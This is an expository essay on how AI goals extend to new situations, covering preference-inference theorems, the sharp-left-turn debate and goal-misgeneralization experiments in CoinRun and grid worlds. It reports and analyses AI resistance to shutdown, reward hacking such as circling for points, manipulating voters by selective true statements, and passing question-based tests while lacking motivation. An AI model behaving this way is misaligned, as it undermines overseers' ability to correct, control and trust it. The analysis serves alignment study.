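Let S be 1 if the face smiles and T be 1 if the caption reads "happy", and write each picture as (S, T). In training the AI sees only (1,1), with reward 1, and (0,0), with reward 0. Once captions can change, (1,0) and (0,1) become possible, and neither has a reward. If rewards must be 0 or 1, there are two ways to fill each gap and therefore four ways to extend the goal:

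| Candidate goal | (1,1) | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Caption | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the AI sees a million more pictures without rewards, it can estimate Q over all four kinds very accurately. It might find that 15% of pictures are smiling faces marked "sad" and 5% are unsmiling faces marked "happy". By Bayes' rule, a candidate's probability after this evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if that candidate were true. The new pictures are equally likely under all four candidates, so if each candidate started at a quarter, each stays at a quarter.

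The AI could avoid this problem only by assuming in advance some link between how common a picture is and how much people value it. For example, it might assume that nobody rewards a caption that anyone can forge. That is a reasonable assumption about people, but the AI can't learn it from the pictures. Two answers from a person, one about each mixed kind of picture, would resolve the ambiguity.

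Unlabelled images still help, because they narrow down what the AI has to ask. Armstrong's example uses images of two handwritten digits, one above the other. A zero over a zero is labelled "zero", and a one over a one is labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit could also distinguish the classes. If each digit is split into a left and a right half, there are four features and 16 possible images. Only two of these have labels, and each of the other 14 could be labelled either way, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 goals fit the training data. If the unlabelled images include zeros over ones and ones over zeros, but never a digit whose halves disagree, then only two unlabelled kinds of image occur, which leaves four distinct goals.

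Observation has dealt with twelve of the fourteen yes-or-no questions, but this count slightly overstates what it settled. It made those twelve irrelevant by showing that the images they concern do not occur, and an AI that can draw could already produce one, such as a digit with mismatched halves. As AIs become more powerful, such questions keep becoming relevant again, which is how the captions became a problem.

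### Any preference fits any behaviour

An AI might try to find the missing answers by watching what people do. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. It usually assumes that the person acts rationally, or rationally apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, published in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

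The model describes a person with two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. R represents what the person wants, and p turns any reward function into behaviour, including all the effects of the person's skill, bias and confusion. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation, so p(R) = π. In this setup the AI knows π completely, so it can predict every action in every situation and would learn nothing from further observation.

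Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, so even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour cannot rule out any preference. The proof takes one line, because a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives meets the condition.

That planner is absurd, of course, and scientists normally deal with absurd hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. The more surprising part of the paper is that simplicity does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and point to three pairs that all fit:

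- The person wants nothing, and simply behaves this way.
- The person is perfectly rational, and wants exactly what they do at every moment.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational, and wants the reverse of everything they do.

Adding a line that applies the planner to the reward function turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few lines also turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs, so these are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour were a billion bits long, these few lines would add a negligible fraction to its length.

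A second result is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to rely on simplicity. Putting a minus sign in front of both the true planner and the true reward leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. The negated pair describes a person who wants the opposite of what they really want and is systematically bad at getting it. The two minus signs add almost no complexity, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact negation.

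In a poker example, both readings are quite human. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out that the odds favor her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have judged from his manner that he holds the winning cards, and want to flatter him with a big win. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two goals are exact opposites on this hand.

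A wrong guess about the reward can lead to bad results. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that an AI that knows nothing about the reward cannot remove this risk by acting carefully. For any policy it follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

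They also tried other measures of simplicity. If a program's running time is counted as well as its length, the absurd pairs still come out as simple. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, doesn't exclude them either, because each absurd pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the standard three, but not the negated pair, whose planner and reward are as complex as the true ones.

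The paper proves less about the pair people would accept than about the absurd pairs. It only conjectures that the acceptable pair is more complex, and supports this with evidence about how much detail human judgements of bias contain. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine, and a full account of someone's irrationality would have to include that difference. Even if the conjecture were false, the negated pair would still tie with the true one in complexity. A critic could also design a programming language in which the true pair has the shortest description, but choosing that language would require already knowing which pair is true.

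Commenters have drawn a parallel with physics. The history of the universe follows from laws and initial conditions, and by the same argument one could put everything into the initial conditions and keep the laws trivial. If so, Occam's razor is weaker everywhere than people suppose. A physicist who only wants to predict what happens next can accept a silly split, because both versions give the same predictions. But the choice of split matters for an AI that acts on the reward half, because it will do very different things for an Alice who wants money and an Alice who wants Bob, even though it would predict her past play perfectly in either case.

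### Assumptions that break the tie

Very little information beyond observed choices may be enough to infer which option a person values more. Under the usual model of noisy rationality, a person picks each option with probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is the option's value to them and β measures how reliably they pick the better one. If someone chooses tea over coffee 70% of the time, then β multiplied by the difference in value equals ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Tea could therefore be worth 0.85 more to them than coffee, with β = 1, or 0.85 less, with β = −1. Observing more choices will not reveal the sign of β, but if we assume that people tend to choose what they like, β is positive and the person prefers tea.

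Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it concerns what a person wants or what counts as acting sensibly. They consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption, because people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. Under it, we would infer that someone who quits smoking every January and starts again every February wants to smoke. Other researchers have built particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into their models. Another proposal, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the data.

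An observer could also look inside the person's head. If Alice's brain ran a program that calculated card odds and called when she was likely to win, her motive would be plain, though the observer would still have to assume that a variable labelled "probability of winning" means what it seems to mean.

Ordinary people often agree about one another's motives and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to them too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. This seems right, and it suggests how a language model could work around the theorem in practice. People's remarks about what others really want are part of their behaviour, and the theorem does not prevent a model trained on enormous amounts of such remarks from learning to predict them. Somebody still has to decide that these predictions, rather than records of what people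 click on or buy, should define the goal. That decision might take only one sentence to write down, but it cannot be derived from data alone, however much there is.

An AI might show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the product and conclude that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the sales would be the same if the advertisements had overridden the customers' judgement without changing their preferences.

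### A value that flips with the blockchain

In 2022, Filan used the Bitcoin blockchain to illustrate a harder problem than constant novelty. He wants his bank balance to be high, but everything he has done also fits wanting it high only until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that. Nobody has seen a chain that long, so nobody can tell from his past choices which goal he has.

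This problem is Nelson Goodman's riddle about "grue", a word for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. Armstrong recognised the riddle and gave several replies to it during the conversation.

One reply was that if Filan really wanted to be poor after a certain block, there should be some evidence of it, such as a plan to cash out or a remark that money becomes evil. Without such evidence, an AI should ignore the possibility, just as scientists ignore the hypothesis that emeralds are green only until a certain date.

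Simplicity also favors the steady goal, because the flipping goal has to specify a block, and picking one out of about a million takes some 20 bits. Under the usual prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so any particular flip is around a million times less likely than the steady goal. About 144 blocks arrive each day, so all the flips that could happen tomorrow are together less than one seven-thousandth as likely as the steady goal. This is consistent with the theorem, because reversing someone's values across their whole life needs only a pair of minus signs, whereas reversing them at a given moment requires specifying the moment. Armstrong, who knew the theorem's lesson, said he was not counting on complexity to solve the problem.

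He also argued that odd extensions cancel out. For every one on which a person suddenly stops caring about something, there is another on which they suddenly care twice as much. He compared this to waving his arm, which might cause a tsunami in three years or prevent one, so nobody takes either possibility into account. Filan asked why the average of wanting something and wanting its opposite would not be zero. His worry is justified, because if the present level of caring is 1, then 0 and 2 average to 1, but a complete reversal is −1, and cancelling it requires an equally likely jump to 3. The cancellation therefore depends on a prior that is symmetrical around the status quo. Armstrong granted that this was exactly the problem of induction.

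His best reply appeals to meta-preferences. People who are asked whether they would like their values to reverse when the blockchain reaches some length will say no. Armstrong noted that this answer is evidence only if we assume something about how people's statements relate to their values, which is the kind of assumption the theorem requires. Programmers might also put such a preference in by hand, perhaps without noticing. Someone who writes a clickbait filter that penalises numbered lists has judged what is good for readers, though the code checks only for lists.

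Armstrong had suggested hedging before Filan brought up his bank balance. An AI could combine the candidate goals conservatively, for instance by adding the logarithms of their scores. In the example of the pictures of faces, suppose an AI has 10,100 units of resources and any number of neutral faces without captions. Making a face smile takes 100 units and adding the caption "happy" takes 1. A smiling face with a happy caption counts under all four candidate goals, and the AI could make 100 of them. But if it gives each candidate a probability of one quarter and maximises the expected reward, it will use everything on captions, because 10,100 captioned neutral faces have an expected reward of 5,050. If people cared about smiles, they get nothing. Adding logarithms rules out any plan that scores zero under any candidate. The best plan then has 50 smiling faces with captions and 5,050 captions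 on neutral faces, which achieves about half the maximum possible score under each candidate.

Hedging works here because the goals can share a budget. Filan pointed out that sharing is impossible with the flipped bank balance, because any gain for one goal is an equal loss for the other. Armstrong agreed that his method does badly with strictly opposed goals, and called the method a placeholder.

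Much of this is ordinary induction. An AI that took seriously the idea that gravity might reverse at block one million would be useless at any job, and the prior that leads it to dismiss that idea can also lead it to dismiss similar ideas about bank balances. A company that builds a capable system will therefore get this kind of induction without separate effort.

But Filan also raised a contrasting case, in which the new development is that everyone's consciousness has switched off. Let B be 1 as long as the blockchain is shorter than a million blocks, and let C be 1 as long as people are conscious. Both have been 1 in all the data so far, so the goals S, S × B and S × C agree on every smile observed. People want the AI to keep valuing smiles when B becomes 0 but to stop when C does. The algebra is the same in both cases, however, so choosing the simplest goal gives S each time, which is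 right for the blockchain but badly wrong for consciousness.

Armstrong conceded that people find it obvious which of these changes matters, and that they use human judgement to see it. An AI could learn the difference because people have written a great deal about consciousness and very little about caring how long a blockchain is, but only if someone has told it to treat such writing as a guide. Experience will not correct the AI as it would with emeralds. If an emerald turned blue, anyone looking would see the mistake, but a world of smiling people who feel nothing would produce no observation that contradicts the goal S.

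### Finding candidates and choosing among them

In 2022 Armstrong believed that a good world model makes the intended goal easy to find. He told Filan that one of the bigger challenges was getting the right extension among the candidates at all. Once an AI is hesitating between videos of happy people and actual happy people, he said, most of the problem is solved, because the AI can hedge or somebody can tell it the answer. In 2026 *Value generalisation theory of change* claims that empirical generalisation "will likely not aid" value generalisation. That is hard to reconcile with the 2022 view, because if finding candidates is most of the problem and a better world model finds them, then ordinary progress in AI solves most of the problem.

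The two views can be reconciled if the earlier one is about finding candidate goals and the later one is about choosing among them. The formalism partly supports this division. Empirical generalisation supplies new features F′, and the AI can then list the goals stated in those features that agree with the old goal on the old cases, as it did with the faces and the digits. But empirical generalisation can't determine which goal to choose, because the four goals stayed at a quarter each however many pictures the AI saw.

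The division breaks down at the step of finding candidate goals. Suppose the AI from the captioned-faces example gets a new job, predicting which pictures people will click on, and clicks depend on the caption and not on the face. If the AI keeps only the features that help prediction, it will drop the smile. Its new model has two kinds of picture, with the caption and without, and training assigned a reward to both. The caption is now the only goal that fits, so the intended goal is no longer a candidate. Worse, the model no longer contains the ambiguity that would have led the AI to ask which goal was intended.

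So a good world model contains the right candidate only if the features people care about also help it predict. Happiness probably helps, since happy and unhappy people behave differently in many ways. A feature that tracks whether a computer copy of a mind feels anything is far less clearly useful, because on some philosophical views the copy would behave the same either way. Armstrong's point that an AI can discard features it no longer needs is strongest for cases like this one and rather weak for everyday human concerns.

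Given this division, his 2022 belief still holds for familiar values, but progress in prediction helps to find candidates only where the relevant features are useful for prediction. In those cases, better prediction may well have put the right candidate inside the network already. Armstrong would probably answer that candidates there are of no use to developers who cannot read them. That is a fair point about large neural networks, but it concerns access to what the AI has learned, not whether the AI has learned it.

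Even the choice seems easy in small cases, where a couple of answers from a person would be enough. It gets harder when another goal fits the training data better than the intended one, as wireheading always does. Armstrong hoped for a formula that would identify wireheading without referring to anyone's values, and he put the probability that one exists at 40%.

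## Whether an AI that understands human values would follow them

An AI that has worked out how people would extend a value to a new case might not act on that knowledge. A good con artist knows what his victims want, sometimes better than their friends do, and uses the knowledge to rob them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns what an AI can learn about the intended goal. Whether the AI would then adopt that goal is a separate question, and researchers disagree sharply about it.

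### Intelligence and final goals

The usual reason for distinguishing between understanding human values and following them is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, as "orthogonal axes along which possible artificial intellects can freely vary". With some caveats, Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal.

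Armstrong defended a slightly narrower version of the orthogonality thesis in *Arguing orthogonality, published form*. He argued that superintelligent agents can exist with essentially any goal, that people able to build a human-level AI could give it any goal, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they build directly or indirectly. He compared the thesis to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but preferred the terms "intelligence" and "final goals" because they have fewer moral connotations.

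Bostrom argues that a very intelligent agent could still keep a foolish goal, because "intelligence" in the thesis means only being good at getting what one wants. He considers the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those on Tuesdays. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be very good at getting what he wants.

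According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent machine could have excellent values or be devoted to making paperclips. Intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee good values, but we can't infer from the thesis which values training is likely to produce.

People who worry about AI usually add that a system may know what its makers meant and not care. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, describes this as the traditional answer in AI alignment in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. On this view, a superintelligent AI with an opportunity to manipulate people would know how humans would extend their ethics to that case, but would have no motive to comply. An agent chooses actions according to its goal, and learning what its makers intended doesn't change that goal. If the boat-racing agent in CoastRunners fully understood its designers, it would know that they wanted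 it to finish the course, but it would keep circling because circling scores more points. The knowledge might even help it keep circling, by letting it predict when they would step in.

This argument assumes that the agent already has a goal, and that the goal makes no reference to what its makers meant. If the goal is to do what they meant, the same discovery would change how the agent acts. So the argument shows that an agent could be indifferent to what its makers meant, but whether to expect this depends on what kind of goal training produces.

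### Why capabilities might generalise further

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claims that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning that an AI's skills will carry over to situations far from its training but its good conduct will not. He guesses that some team will eventually build an AI that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats, much as humans reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. He calls this transition the "sharp left turn".

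Soares thinks skills carry over because very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Training therefore moves towards the same set of skills from many starting points, and he calls that set an attractor well. The system's goals remain a free parameter. An AI needs much the same physics to design a hospital scanner as to design a weapon, so getting better at physics doesn't determine its goals.

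*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes's review of the dispute, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's explanation of the difference. A false belief makes an AI's predictions fail, so training corrects it, but a wrong goal that matches the training signal on every case tested produces no failure for training to correct. In the example of the captioned faces, an AI that pursued captions would have earned full reward on every training picture, as would an AI that pursued smiles.

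Soares also expects new skills to weaken an AI's existing good behavior. A system that is switched off can achieve very little, so a habit of accepting shutdown conflicts with almost any goal. He thinks the system will override such habits as it reasons better, just as people who learn arithmetic stop making their old mistakes.

Soares imagines a company whose AI does well in every test. It pursues objectives that its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from video games, refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answers moral dilemmas as well as it answers anything else. After the left turn, what it learned about clear thinking still holds, but what it learned about shutdown no longer does. Soares gives little weight to good answers on moral questions because he expects them either way. He admits this means that sceptics of his view will probably stay sceptical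 until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might AIs that passed certain capability thresholds without a left turn, but he doesn't specify the thresholds.

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, and it worked through drives such as hunger and lust because apes could not reason about genes. Humans can, yet they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. Soares observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of a good meal with calculations about reproduction.

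Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), rejects the comparison with evolution. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once humans could pass on their learning in bulk, knowledge grew far faster than genes could change, which explains the sudden jump in human abilities. AI developers can't produce a similar jump in the same way, because language models already learn from accumulated human knowledge. This is a good objection to the claim that the turn would be sudden, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's point about goals that agree on every training case, because that point doesn't depend on evolution.

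### Simplicity and self-correction

A neural network tends to settle on a fairly simple solution among those that fit its training data. General methods of reasoning are more compact than a list of answers to every problem, so this bias towards simplicity favours skills that generalise. It may not favour good conduct in the same way, even though "be honest with people" is also a simple rule.

But the rule has to fit the data that developers collect, including its mistakes. Suppose people compare 10,000 pairs of answers, and in 300 of them prefer a flattering falsehood to the truth. A model that always tells the truth disagrees with these raters 300 times, while a model that says whatever they will like never does. Simplicity could still favour the honest model, but that advantage would have to outweigh 300 errors, or 600 with twice as much data of the same kind.

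Mistakes in a training task do less harm to an AI's general skill than to its values. An AI that exploits a loophole in a badly written coding test learns the wrong lesson about that test, but it still gets useful practice in finding loopholes. Nearly any demanding task rewards better reasoning, whatever its developers intended, whereas only carefully chosen data favours a particular set of values.

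Capable systems also correct mistakes in their own skills. A warehouse robot that underestimates the weight of a certain type of box will drop one and revise its estimate. If the robot has learned to value its supervisors' approval more than their safety, dropping boxes won't reveal that error. The robot might reflect on its goals and change some of them, but it would judge each change by the goals it had at the time.

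Human ratings correct an AI's goals as well as its skills, so the contrast is less absolute than Yudkowsky's version suggests. However, the correction ends when people stop rating, and people can't correct errors they don't notice. The argument is a good reason to expect an AI's goals to be somewhat wrong, but it doesn't show how wrong they would be, or that a small error would be disastrous.

### Why alignment might generalise further

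Beren Millidge (2024) takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. A passing conjecture in a paper on training language models from human feedback prompted him to think about the question. In such training, a reward model scores the answers that another model, the policy, produces. The conjecture was that the reward model usually generalises better than the policy, and Millidge thinks this reflects a general difference between judging and doing.

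Developers often build the scorer by attaching a small network, or even a single layer, to a large language model, and this is enough to turn the model's internal states into useful scores. Judging outcomes therefore seems to require little beyond what a system already uses to understand the world. Language models also distinguish ethical from unethical situations about as well as people do, which is unsurprising because their training data contains many arguments about values.

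The optimists also have theoretical reasons. Checking a proof, for example, generally takes far less work than finding one. Byrnes illustrates their point with a super-plague. He has no idea how to make one, but he firmly opposes making it. An AI that had learned this preference could reject plans well beyond anything he could devise.

Millidge adds that a judge unsure whether an outcome is good can call it bad and usually lose little. This kind of pessimism doesn't help an engineer work out which bridge will stand.

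He sees the same pattern in people. Small children know what they want, and notice when they don't have it, long before they can get it. He also claims that very few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. That seems too strong, given how many societies accepted slavery for centuries. The example of children is better, although it concerns their own wants in situations much less strange than the ones Armstrong has in mind.

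Soares could accept most of this, because he too expects AIs to judge moral questions well. The main disagreement is over whether developers can make an AI act on those judgements. Millidge considers this trivial for an AI that plans explicitly, since its designers can have it choose the plan it rates morally best. Those ratings then define its goal, so if its judgement generalises well, its alignment does too. He admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that acts partly from trained habit.

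Millidge also acknowledges a weakness of explicit planners, which is that a policy that optimises hard against a judge may find plans the judge wrongly approves. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. Someone who submits ten harmful plans will almost certainly get none approved, but a planner that searches a million of them will find about a hundred that pass. Even if judging is easier than planning, the judge must therefore remain reliable when a planner searches far more widely than the judge's testers did.

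### Concepts before goals

Another argument for optimism comes from how language models are trained. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text, and only afterwards, with far less data, train them to behave in particular ways. By then a model already has concepts such as honesty, harm and suffering. Natural selection, by contrast, could not give an ape the goal of passing on genes, because no ape had the concept of a gene. If the right concepts are already inside the model, training can direct the model towards them instead of building human values from nothing.

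Pointing can go wrong, because the examples that fit "honesty" mostly fit "what raters consider honest" as well, and a good language model has both concepts. This is a milder version of the problem with the smiles and captions, since the candidates are now human concepts with names, and developers can say which one they mean. Early experiments have had mixed results. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that identical fine-tuning could lead to different values depending on which description of intended behaviour the models had been trained on beforehand. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effect of a similar method faded on tests less like the training.

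A pointer also has to keep working as the model learns more. A model may have a good concept of human flourishing today but divide up the world quite differently after years of research. Armstrong's original question about splintering is whether the goal would follow the concept through that change.

### Supervision, autonomous learning and new concepts

Byrnes thinks the two sides are largely picturing different AIs. Optimists picture one that people train and supervise closely, while pessimists picture one that keeps learning by itself. Mathematicians shut in a building for a month with only pens and paper, for example, would come out knowing more mathematics without any new data, because they would propose ideas, keep the ones that held together and build on those. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could improve in a similar way because it could always check who had won. Humans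 can do this even in fields with no such check, because they have some sense of whether an idea is plausible.

In January 2025 Byrnes judged that publicly available models could not do this to any significant degree, partly because they could not remove a belief from their permanent knowledge after finding it wrong. That judgement is now old for this field, but his argument depends only on AIs learning this way at some point.

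Such an AI would keep changing its own situation, since every discovery brings new options and new ways of describing old ones. Byrnes tells a story about a demigod called Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to pass on their genes. She gave them a taste for sweet food and an aversion to pain, then left. When she comes back, she finds ice cream, video games, Ozempic and hormonal contraception. The drives she installed have led people to build a world she did not foresee.

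Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, whose replies Byrnes summarises, think someone in Ev's position should be fairly satisfied, because most people still want children and their descendants may one day settle the universe. Byrnes answers that it depends on what Ev wanted. She may never have considered whether people would still be passing on their genes if medicine replaced DNA with a cancer-proof molecule. Her own goal would then have splintered, and she could not repair it by studying humans more closely.

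If people take part in every discovery, they can say what they think of each new option as it appears, and an AI's values need to be extended only a little at a time. Byrnes suspects that much of the optimism comes from people using AI models this way now, as tools. He does not expect this to last. The AIs that some people hope will replace human researchers, or make them ten times as productive, would make most discoveries without human involvement.

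Optimists who accept this need the AI's motives to last through a long series of changes in its concepts. An AI that designs proteins, for example, would have to use its inventiveness only on proteins, not on finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes considers this neither safe by default nor hopeless. He says only that plans to make a learned concept, such as human flourishing, an AI's permanent goal are "not completely certain to cause human extinction". The goal would have to survive every later change in the AI's ontology without anyone correcting it, and he knows of no historical precedent that would help predict whether it could.

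Millidge's evidence is therefore most relevant to closely supervised systems that encounter new concepts slowly. For a system that invents the concepts itself, that evidence is much weaker and Soares's argument is more plausible, although neither Millidge nor Soares has evidence from such a system.

### Able to extend concepts, and disposed to

Carlsmith thinks much of philosophy consists of extending human concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. He calls an AI's ability to do this in a human-like way "Capability" and its tendency to actually do so "Disposition". He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire Capability eventually by default, because a system better than humans at everything would also be better at philosophy. Capability might come too late to help with safety research on earlier systems, but his main concern is Disposition.

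An AI could have Capability even after dropping a human concept from its own model of the world, because it could still predict what people who use the concept would say. Similarly, an anthropologist can learn which acts a village considers taboo without being horrified by them.

Carlsmith asks for human-like philosophy rather than correct philosophy because there may be no single correct answer. People could extend their current moral practice in several ways to decide whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. They may still want the decision to follow their own way of reasoning, even if they can't describe that reasoning. Aliens might come to agree with humans on how to judge whether a new technology is safe, but perhaps not on ethics.

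But he thinks safety requires less of this than many people suppose. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to understand that people don't want it to kill everyone or lie about its motives. It could also use what he calls "schmonesty", a slightly inhuman concept that differs from honesty in odd cases but matches it in the important ones. Such a concept is safer as a limit on conduct than as a goal to maximise, because an AI trying to be as schmonest as possible would tend towards the odd cases. This partly answers the simplicity argument, since slightly wrong goals may be good enough for many purposes.

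Manipulation is his clearest exception. Suppose an AI can predict how a voter would react to each of fifty true statements about a candidate. It might decide that person's vote without lying, by choosing which five to mention. The ordinary concept of manipulation developed among people with roughly equal powers of persuasion, and does not clearly cover this case. If the AI extended the concept badly, people might not notice, because the AI would be influencing what they paid attention to. The AI itself would have to extend the concept well and then act on it.

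### Building the extension into the goal

Armstrong wants to design AIs so that understanding and motivation are linked. In his formal definitions, explicit value generalisation replaces the old goal u with a new goal u′ in the same step that updates the features. The AI would then never have an updated model of the world with a goal still defined in terms of the old model, and nobody would need to get it to adopt the right goal afterwards.

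His answer assumes that developers can install a goal in an AI. Soares thinks this is harder than deciding what the goal should be. He cites a test Yudkowsky has long proposed, in which an AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate and then do nothing else. Whatever its beliefs about human values, a team that could reliably get this result would have shown that it can direct a powerful system and make it stop.

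In a planner that ranks plans by an explicit formula u, a programmer could simply replace u with u′. A large neural network may contain no such formula. If a module in the network computed u′, the rest of the network might use the result only to predict people, and not to choose its actions.

If the extension mechanism were successfully installed, the pessimists' point about AIs preserving their goals would help Armstrong. An AI that judges changes to its goals by its existing goals would tend to keep a good mechanism for the same reason that it would keep a bad goal. It would also protect any flaws in the mechanism, unless the mechanism had been designed to find its own flaws. Armstrong's approach therefore requires installing the mechanism early, while people can still modify the AI, and the mechanism must already be good enough to handle changes of ontology that nobody has been able to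 test.

### What progress in capability would deliver

If an AI that understands human values would largely be motivated to follow them, companies are already developing most of value extrapolation while they improve their models for other reasons. As models came to understand the world better, they would also make better judgements about human values, and a modest amount of further training would make them act on those judgements. A separate mechanism like Armstrong's would add fairly little, though people would still have to decide whose values to use and protect the part of the system that makes these judgements from a planner that searches for its errors.

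If understanding human values doesn't motivate an AI to follow them, the same progress would produce only the understanding. A future model might explain better than any philosopher how people would extend the concept of "suffering" to a computer copy of a mind, and then run a million suffering copies because doing so served its goal. It would still give users excellent ethical advice when asked. Better understanding would also make the missing motivation harder to detect, because a system that can predict the answers people want can give those answers in any test that consists of questions.

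AIs' motivation to follow human values might keep up with their understanding as long as people supervise each step, but fall behind once AIs form new concepts without supervision. A good record with supervised assistants would then be genuine, but it would be weak evidence about later systems. Asking an AI for its verdicts cannot show whether its motivation has kept up. A more useful experiment would train a system on data that fits two goals, put it in a situation where the goals conflict, and record which one it pursues.

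## Experiments with image classifiers and game-playing agents

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which it starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. They trained it for 200 million time-steps on 100,000 levels. The coin was always at the far right, so the training fitted the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level equally well. When they then put the coin in random places, so that the two goals conflicted, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies well, so its skills had carried over to the new levels, but its pursuit of the coin had not.

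An agent that runs right picks up some coins by accident, so its score alone doesn't show how much it is aiming for them. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see, and found that their agent hit the coin somewhat more often than that. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs. Making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's average reward, which suggests that the agent was not steering towards the coin at all.

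The original agent had two different wrong goals, one in each part of its network. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found that a visible coin made no discernible difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of a level. They then made the wall at the end permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the actor reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right, although the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. Anyone who repaired the critic would therefore still have had to retrain the actor.

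### Adding variety to the training levels

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour on the new ones, and doing so in more levels helped further. The incentive to learn about the coin was surprisingly small. If an agent that always runs right misses 45% of the coins that are out of place, and only 2% of levels have such coins, it loses just 0.9% of the available reward. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

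Whether companies would develop value extrapolation anyway depends partly on whether such a fix also improves ordinary performance, as it should if extending goals and being capable draw on the same ability. It also depends on whether a developer interested only in performance would have found the fix.

On the original CoinRun levels, running right and getting the coin earn the same reward, so correcting the agent's goal could not raise its score there, and developers would have had no low score to investigate. But a developer who expected the coin to move would naturally have added levels with the coin in other places, which is easy and requires no theory of goals.

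The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. In a maze game, an agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, and enlarged the region in successive experiments. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner still brought it close to the cheese, so the variety rarely exposed the mistake.

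In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake if its designers cared about shape rather than colour, but the training levels were consistent with either goal.

Shah and colleagues also built small grid worlds in which a wrong goal did reduce the agent's reward. In one of them, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first every improvement in chopping raised its reward, until it was clearing all the trees in most copies of the world. Its reward then stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned from the reward alone to stop chopping when only a few trees remained, so a developer who simply kept training for performance would have got the intended behaviour. But in a version where a cleared forest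 never grows back, the agent cut down every tree and could not recover.

A second grid world has apples to collect, monsters to avoid and shields that destroy monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around during training, and in longer episodes they kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Here a developer could have fixed the goal by accident by making the training episodes longer.

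One DeepMind agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving. The agent's developers had suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

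These experiments are now old, and they used small networks trained on a single game or task. Shah and colleagues also say that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples give little idea of how common it is.

### Snow, rulers and hospitals

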